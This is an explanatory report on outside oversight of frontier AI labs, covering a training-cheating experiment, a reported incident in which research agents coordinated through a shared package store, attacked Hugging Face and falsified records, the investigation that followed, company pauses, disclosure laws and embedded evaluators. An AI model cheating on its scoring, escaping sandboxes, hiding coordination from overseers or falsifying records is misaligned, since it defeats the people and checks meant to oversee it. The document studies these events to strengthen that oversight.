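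To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models did not go as far in the same simulations. The experiment used an unusually high concentration of bad environments, and Anthropic says that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misbehaviour. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people assessing a model's safety should look at how the company trained it.

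Even a company's own pre-release tests can miss serious problems. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had found no sign of misalignment that severe. Some models also do damage without ever approaching release, as happened at OpenAI in July.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started experiments with ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, and intended to isolate them from one another. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets can't be broken into in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

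About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July, some of them began an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 700 eventually joined. Their chains of thought suggest that they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. They had worked out how to generate the right answers within hours of setting up the message board, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained those answers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had apparently never put such a check in place.

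About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, so a rule requiring outside tests before release would not have applied to it. Even with full access to the company's systems, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount from a UN scientific panel's brief.

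### Six days on site

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. OpenAI first gave them two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

The extra visits made a difference. On the first two, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out that this selection might be incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen with a broader search. On that visit they also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name. That agent had coordinated much of the cheating.

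They had about 1,300 transcripts, more than they could read. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word). At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days would finish fewer than three transcripts of that length.

The investigators therefore used AI agents to search and summarise the records. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. METR describes several of their mistakes. One agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's systems but did not make clear that the attempt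 was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could but could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

The investigators also had incomplete records, which they estimate covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the examples the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotation from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. The investigators stand by their conclusions but admit that their judgement calls were affected by a worry that harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

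The agreed scope left out several of the most important questions. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that they did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. The report, published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, gives a detailed account of what the agents did in one week. This is impressive for so short an investigation, and far more than outsiders usually learn. But nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that the repairs would work when the company restarted its largest training run two days after the report came out.

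The investigation also suggests that checking will take longer as companies run more agents. Hiring more reviewers won't be enough if each agent produces more text than a person can read in a week. Reviewers will have to use AI to read the records, and they will need to test that AI on cases with known answers to see how far they can trust it.

### Reviewing during training

One remedy is to spread outside checks over a model's whole life. The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing when a model in training overtakes the best earlier one, when a company adds important tools to a released model, and when outside research makes new abilities possible. Apollo Research argues for outside assessments of training runs. It concedes that developers know their own training better than any outsider could, but says outside specialists can study how deceptive behaviour emerges in several companies'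 models and report a conclusion without revealing trade secrets. This works only if many developers agree to take part.

Continuous review would catch events that no test at the end could show, such as the three discarded days of Mythos training. It would also reduce the rush before release, since evaluators would already know the model. They might still fall behind, as Anthropic's own staff did with the flow of new environments in the spring, despite having full access all year.

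A stricter remedy is to delay the work until the review is done. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of safety cases in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to use a safety case to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release.

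OpenAI moved towards this idea after its incidents. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it says that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI conducts these reviews itself, and its internal advisory group and the Foundation's safety committee may examine them.

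If outsiders had to approve each case, the burden of delay would shift to the company. A single team that took 120 days per review could clear about three models a year, compared with about ten released at 35-day intervals. The company would then have a strong reason to pay for more teams and hand over documents promptly, but also to press for easier reviews. Whether the arrangement worked would therefore depend on who chose the reviewers and who could dismiss them.

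### Publishing two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a remedy that a company could adopt immediately. The company would publish two durations for each new generation of model. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review defined in advance. They avoid calling it the time to understand because a team can finish a review on schedule and still be wrong about the system.

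The proposal sets no safe ratio between the two numbers. It is meant to address "review debt", which builds up when a company starts training or releasing a new model before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one. The company would therefore also announce in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step.

A rule that no new model may go ahead until the last review is complete matters more than how long it takes to build or check a model. Suppose a company takes 200 days to build each model and evaluators take 120 days to check it. If the company works on several models at once and releases one every 35 days, a single team will review only 29% of them, even though checking a model is faster than building one. The rule would prevent this problem, which readers could notice only if they knew the release dates and the number of teams.

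A company could also manipulate the numbers by starting the building clock late or defining the review narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish their own figures and definitions until an outside supervisor eventually keeps both clocks. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in the idea. It is still worth trying because it takes little effort and reveals little to rivals. But the clocks would not have recorded the two months between the first warning signs at OpenAI and the July audit, since those signs came from training and evaluation rather than a review of a new model. The clocks also have nothing to do with whether a company should be building the next model at all.

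### The pauses of 2026

Companies often argue that competition leaves them no time to wait. Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
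| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer, longer for some |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Until some time in August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September to 1 October |

These pauses were expensive and delayed other work. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites expert estimates that the company spent $4 million to $15 million on computing just to investigate the attack. During its spring security drive, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Both companies were preparing for stock-market listings that summer, according to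 Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so they had a strong financial reason to look fast and reliable.

The pauses are also some evidence against the claim that a company can't slow down alone. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outran its control over them. Anthropic reasoned in part that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe if others carried on. OpenAI then paused alone, as far as the public knew, days after Anthropic insisted it had no need to slow down. OpenAI did not visibly lose its place at the frontier, and it began releasing Astra in early September.

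But two weeks is too short to test the argument properly. It is less than half of Anthropic's average interval between releases, and OpenAI then continued with smaller training runs under stricter controls. Anthropic's pause did not visibly interrupt its releases either. Fable 5.1 came out the day after the company disclosed the pause, and Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, the shortest of the three gaps. Both had probably finished most of their training by then. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from September, describes the pause in reinforcement learning as the more important of Anthropic's two, but apparently smaller than OpenAI's.

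Outsiders had little part in Anthropic's summer pauses. The company disclosed them in a post on 31 August, which Axios reported the next day in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic had probably already stopped some training when it was telling the public that it had no need to slow down. One of the pauses reduced outside checking, because external evaluators couldn't run hacking tests on unreleased models until they had agreed new precautions with Anthropic.

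OpenAI's September pause followed the same pattern. The company stopped work after a research model exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October with tighter controls. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. The company says it will continue to do so until better safeguards justify a change, but hasn't said what those safeguards would be. CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. They may have told OpenAI earlier, but it resumed work without waiting for them to publish.

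Both companies paused after incidents they could no longer ignore, and used the time to repair their own systems. Neither is known to have paused to give outside evaluators more time. A company that can halt its largest training run for several weeks to repair a sandbox could also delay a release for several weeks while outside evaluators finish a review.

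## What the law requires companies to reveal about internal research

OpenAI and Anthropic decided when to pause in 2026, and largely decided how much to tell the public about it. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that leave companies less choice about what to disclose, though none makes a company publish its research plans. The laws address internal research through its risks, requiring a company to explain how it handles certain risks and to send officials some of its own assessments, mostly in confidence.

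### California's SB 53

The other two states copied much of their law from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The act applies once a company starts training a large enough model, so it can cover a company that has no finished model. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, those with revenues above $500 million a year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Two of the ten required topics concern internal research. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

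The state can penalise a company for not following the framework it wrote for itself, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises to precise ones. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A company that dropped a promise to pause training, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would only have to explain the change publicly, and only if the promise was in its framework.

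A separate duty, the one closest to research, requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months unless they give the office another reasonable schedule in writing. The act doesn't specify what an assessment must cover or how much of it the summary must include.

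Suppose a company puts a third of its research computing into automating AI research. It assesses the risk, concludes that it is low, and sends the state a two-page summary explaining why. The company doesn't have to disclose the goal or the share of computing devoted to it. The summary is also exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read it. The act lets the state pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

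Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

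It is unclear whether the July attack on Hugging Face would qualify. Nobody is known to have been hurt, but some of the agents falsified records during a hacking test that was not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could argue that agents looking for clues about a scoring system don't make a catastrophe more likely, since the act defines one as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An official could reply that hundreds of agents attacking another company without permission is just the kind of warning the law was written for. The company decides first whether an incident qualifies, because officials may not know that it happened.

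A company may redact the documents it publishes under the act where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about that much every eight minutes. The publicity would probably hurt a listed company more than the fine.

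One part of SB 53 does concern the direction of research. If the state funds it, this part would set up a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that benefits the public. Three members would represent labour unions and three would come from public-interest groups. The plan must include a process for deciding which projects get computing time. CalCompute would let a public body choose some research projects, but would give it no say over the companies' research.

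### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 was stronger than the final law. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the whole text with one close to California's and removed the prohibition. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

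The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, differs from California's in ways that affect internal research. A company needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Officials may share the summaries with other government bodies, but the public still can't see them. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

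New York is also creating an office to run the scheme within its Department of Financial Services, which has power to make rules, while California's emergency office has no general power to do so. New York could probably require each summary to state, for example, what share of AI-written training code a person had reviewed. A rule requiring companies to state their research goals would be harder to defend, because the act is about catastrophic risk.

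A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, and it can be fined $1,000 a day for failing to file. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded company must list only those who own at least 50%. Because Anthropic is now publicly traded, it will have to tell New York less about its owners.

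The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a research model that a company trained and used entirely in California would fall outside it. A company with researchers in a New York office would find it harder to keep a model outside the act. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

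### Illinois' SB 315 and the auditors

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on the same day as New York's law and carries the same penalties. According to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), large developers must send their internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency, and report incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours.

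Illinois adds a compulsory outside audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as an obligation "with no analog in California or New York law". Every year from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

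An auditor can catch a company that promised to test its internal models before wide use and then didn't. This improves on California's act, which doesn't require anyone outside the company to check what it reports. But the auditor compares the company's conduct with the company's own framework, so the imaginary Larkfield, which planned to replace all its human researchers within three years, would pass if its framework described its safeguards accurately. The audit duty also begins only about two months before March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

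An audit could test whether researchers understand their work as well as whether a company complies with the law. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that an independent auditor pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. No state requires such an audit, which would let an outsider stop research in progress, but only if the researchers didn't understand it.

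Two California bills from 2025 deal with who may do such checking. SB 813, as first written, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, similar to the licensed verifiers that Freedman and Hadfield favour. Certified developers would have had a defence against some personal-injury lawsuits, which would have given them a reason to invite scrutiny. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would make them easier to trust by publishing information about them and taking complaints. Neither bill, as first written, would have required auditors to examine a company's choice of research.

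### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, covers more companies than the American state laws because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. The Act also exempts much more research than the state laws do.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts any research, testing or development activity before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

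Read alone, these provisions would exempt nearly everything that happens inside a frontier developer before release, but other parts of the act impose some duties during training if the model is headed for the European market. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen while it is still planning the training. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use.

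It is hard to tell whether the act's duties apply to a model that a company never sells but uses to build its next one. According to the preamble, they shouldn't apply to a company's own model if it is used only internally, the use isn't essential to a product or service for others, and nobody's rights are affected. But the preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A regulator could argue that a model which wrote most of its successor's code was essential to a product. The company could answer that it used the model only in California, and only for research before going to market, which Article 2 exempts. The company probably has the stronger argument, since courts can use a preamble to interpret the articles but not to override them. The research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack would probably be exempt too,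 since OpenAI never meant to sell it.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains the act's requirements in more detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Under Measure 7.1, a company's report on each model must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". A company would therefore have to disclose that one model had helped to build another. None of the state laws expressly requires this disclosure.

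The company sends this report to the Commission's AI Office around the time the model goes on sale, when the research is already over. The office keeps the report confidential, and the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The measure also covers what the model does, so a company can comply without explaining why it wants AI to take over the work.

Europe has by far the strongest penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's current annual rate of turnover, $68 billion, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, two thousand times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. These last two powers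 cover only the European market, so a company could still use a withdrawn model for research in San Francisco.

### The four laws side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models at least partly in New York | Much the same as California | Providers of models on the EU market, above 10²⁵ operations |
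| Reports on internal use | Summaries of risk assessments, on a schedule the company may set | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Regular summaries of risk assessments | How the company uses the model to develop others, reported around release |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | AI Office |
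| What the public sees | Framework, report at release, yearly incident totals | The same, plus a list of registered developers | Framework, report at release, redacted audit | Summaries, where needed |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Covers risks of research? | Yes, if catastrophic | Yes, if catastrophic | Yes, with an outside check | Yes, for models going on sale |
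| Covers choice of research? | No, apart from plans for CalCompute | No | No | No, though it reveals some uses |

### Unsettled matters in Washington

Federal action could remove some of these duties. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and his policy framework calls for Congress to override state laws on AI development. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California acts prime targets. An executive order alone can't cancel a state law, so the outcome depends largely on Congress and the courts. If they struck down the state acts without replacing them, US officials would lose the only regular reports on internal use that companies are legally required to give them.

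The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 doesn't bind the companies that signed it, so it isn't a substitute for a legal requirement. Public promises can still have some legal force in America. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a firm that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it would run some risk. The FRONTIER Act is a bill and creates no duties unless Congress passes it.

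Investigators can obtain more of a company's internal records than any of the reporting laws require it to disclose. The Federal Trade Commission, which has been looking into AI developers, can compel a company under investigation to produce documents and answer questions. It could demand a memo about research goals if the memo bore on possible deception or unfair competition. But the commission can't pursue a company merely for choosing an unwise project, and it generally keeps what it collects confidential while it investigates.

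Congressional committees have more freedom in what they ask, because they may investigate almost anything on which Congress could legislate, including whether companies should automate AI research at all. They can subpoena documents and witnesses and hold public hearings. In 2024, five senators sent OpenAI a letter asking about its 20% pledge, and the company could choose how to answer. A committee could have subpoenaed the figures. It couldn't have ordered OpenAI to use its computing power differently, which would take a new law, and members can lose interest in an inquiry once the hearing is over. But a congressional inquiry is the only instrument here for asking a company's leaders directly whether the research should be done.

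### What else companies could disclose

The state laws require summaries of internal risk but don't specify what the summaries should contain. Charnock and colleagues wrote a list of 15 disclosures partly to fill this gap. They group the items under four headings and, for each heading, consider how disclosure could do harm and how to limit that harm. The last column of the table compares their list with the laws above.

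| Heading | What the company would disclose | Risk | Remedy | Does a law require it already? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; internal models' share of inference computing; large gaps in ability between internal and public models | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up; repeated testing is a burden | Tell regulators first and the public later; publish relative figures; test after major updates or every 90 days | No state law does. The EU Code covers the abilities of models going on sale |
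| Usage | Tasks the models do; how long they run without human steering; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Reveals working methods; invites criticism of weak supervision | Broad public summary, with details for a trusted party | Tasks: yes, under the EU Code, around release. The rest: no |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards in place; how the company has tried to break them; scores on tests for misalignment and monitorability | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, to evade safeguards; poor results embarrass the company | Publish training methods for alignment; send details of safeguards through secure channels | In outline: state frameworks must describe how companies reduce risk. Test scores for internal models: no |
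| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; behaviour the company watches for and its planned response; how it updates its practices; who has access | Exposes weak procedures; companies may avoid looking for problems, or excuse their own by pointing to worse rivals | Public summary, with confidential outside review | In outline: state frameworks and the EU Code cover internal governance. Prohibited uses and access: no |

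Monitorability here means how well people can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning and actions.

In this comparison, the laws mostly require companies to describe their procedures, while the items that no law requires are mostly measurements, such as the share of training changes that an expert has checked. A written procedure can stay the same while the work it covers changes. For example, a company's framework might promise "appropriate human review" of AI-written code. If its engineers read 80% of the changes to its training process in January and 15% in December, under the same framework, the company could argue that it had kept its promise all year. A regulator who had both percentages would at least know to ask about the drop.

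Charnock and colleagues accept that companies would face trade-offs in disclosing all this, so they pick four items to start with: the behaviour a company watches for and how it would respond, the gap between internal and public models, the safeguards on internal models, and the share of training changes that experts review. They propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a company may use a model for months on work that never leads to a particular release.

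A company can turn some of these items into legal duties by promising them. In its February 2026 safety policy, Anthropic says its risk reports will cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models. If a company puts such a promise in the framework it publishes under California's act, the attorney general can sue the company for breaking it. As Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, the whole approach is weak because outsiders can't easily check a report without access to the models. They think a company has little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against it later. That may be too generous, since a report that leaves out bad news is harder to challenge than a false one.

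The list would still give outsiders a far better picture of how fast a company is automating its research, but not of why it is doing so. None of the 15 items covers what the company is trying to build, what else it considered doing with the same computing power, or what finding would make it stop. Those omissions make sense in a paper about showing that internal models are safe, but a company could disclose everything on the list without having to defend its research agenda.

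### The case for stopping at risk

Lawmakers have good reasons to regulate the dangers of research but not the choice of research. Officials can roughly estimate how likely a project is to kill people or cause a billion dollars of damage, and officials, companies and courts can argue over the same evidence. Nobody has a comparable measure for deciding whether AI research should run without human researchers in three years or in thirty. An official who could refuse such a project would have to rely on personal judgement or a governor's wishes, and the company couldn't know beforehand what the law allowed.

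American review boards for research on human subjects weigh the risks to participants against the expected benefits, and can refuse permission. Under federal regulations, however, boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as its effects on public policy, as risks. This keeps a board that is competent to judge the safety of a drug trial from vetoing a study because it dislikes what the findings might lead to.

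Most people everywhere agree that a company shouldn't cause a mass-casualty accident, so New York does little harm by enforcing that on everyone's behalf. But people disagree deeply about how far AI should replace human work, and a New York state office has no mandate to decide that for the rest of the world.

Limiting scrutiny to risk is still not entirely neutral, because legislators chose which harms to count. In all three states, they left out mass unemployment and one company's lasting control over an industry. When officials find no catastrophic risk in a project that could cause either, the public may hear that it passed a safety review and assume that someone considered its other possible harms.

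Other laws consider a project's purpose as well as its risks, without letting officials pick projects at will. In Britain, the authority that licenses research on human embryos may approve a project only if it seems necessary or desirable for one of the purposes that Parliament has listed. This works partly because it is easy to tell when research uses an embryo. Automated AI research has no clear boundary with ordinary programming, so a similar law would need a definition that companies couldn't avoid by renaming the work.

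The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 takes a lighter approach. Before a federal agency starts a project that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish the project's purpose and compare the alternatives, including doing nothing. A court can delay the project until the agency has done this properly, but the act doesn't require the agency to choose the least harmful option. Developers complain, with some justification, that the reviews have grown long and that opponents use lawsuits to delay projects they couldn't otherwise defeat, and AI companies would fear the same from a similar law.

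A short disclosure requirement would avoid most of those problems. A state could add three items to the summaries that companies already file: the goal of any large project to automate AI research, roughly what share of the company's research computing it uses, and the findings that would halt it. No official would have to approve the answers, so the argument against letting governments choose research is much weaker here. Companies might well answer with slogans about benefiting humanity. The state acts prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own framework, so legislators would have to extend that prohibition to statements of purpose. They would also have to make the answers public, because the summaries are now confidential and the officials who receive them have authority only over risk.

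## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two companies began letting outsiders inspect their research from within, although no law yet required it. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company and have nearly the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

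Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would stay permanently, have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and publish their findings without its editorial control. The same day, Altman called evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and promised OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

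Anthropic's risk reports and system cards already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted evaluators to check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

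These tasks concern whether a company does its research safely. Evaluators could also help indirectly with the question of whether the research should happen now, because companies that agreed to slow down would need someone to confirm that the others were keeping to the limit. Amodei expects such checks to make voluntary standards work better. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself at all and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race.

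### The agreements

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, in September. METR followed on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research laboratory that tests AI models) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside them).

| | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI and its four assessors |
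|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, with no end date announced | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years | Apollo: six people for four months |
| Payment | METR takes none | Anthropic pays | METR takes none |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, with set exclusions | Unsettled in October | Particular models, records and staff, agreed for each assessment |
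| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Model tests, simulated attacks, and whether models behave as intended | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories | Unsettled in October | Assessors publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Power to stop work | None announced | None announced | None announced |

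### Who chooses and who pays

In all these agreements, the company chose its own evaluators. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the team.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third tier adds employee-level access, and METR was its only member in October. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, was in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

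Anthropic has a reasonable argument for starting cautiously, since new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a working relationship. But an evaluator hoping for promotion to a higher tier has a reason to be polite about the chapter it is reviewing. Protection against retaliation, which the Forum of evaluators discussed below asks for, would not stop a company from rewarding a gentle report with a promotion.

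Money creates a second form of dependence. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies do give it access and free use of their models, which can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with other non-profits that would use their own funds. This keeps the company's money out of the evaluation, but the amount of checking then depends on what donors will pay for.

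Accenture's position is harder to defend. Anthropic pays it for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so a harsh report could cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. No similar ban yet applies to AI evaluators, although Illinois will bar auditors with a financial interest in a developer from conducting the audits the state requires. As a large consultancy, though, Accenture can afford to hire and train more evaluators than the non-profits can.

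Goodfire's independence is also doubtful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, which includes helping them debug training runs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may make models safer, but people who help build a system are poorly placed to judge it.

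### What the evaluators can see

METR's six staff at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Outsiders can learn much more this way because they can ask engineers in the office what went wrong last week, rather than having to guess from official documents which other records to request.

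Accounts differ on what METR can't see. CNA's fuller report of the announcement describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. An earlier CNA report and UA.News instead list them as categories that Anthropic can remove from METR's publications. The second arrangement would be much better for outsiders, because METR's staff could use what they learned about a model's architecture to judge whether the company's safety claims are true, even if they couldn't publish it. Without that access, they would have to take the company's word on matters such as how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down.

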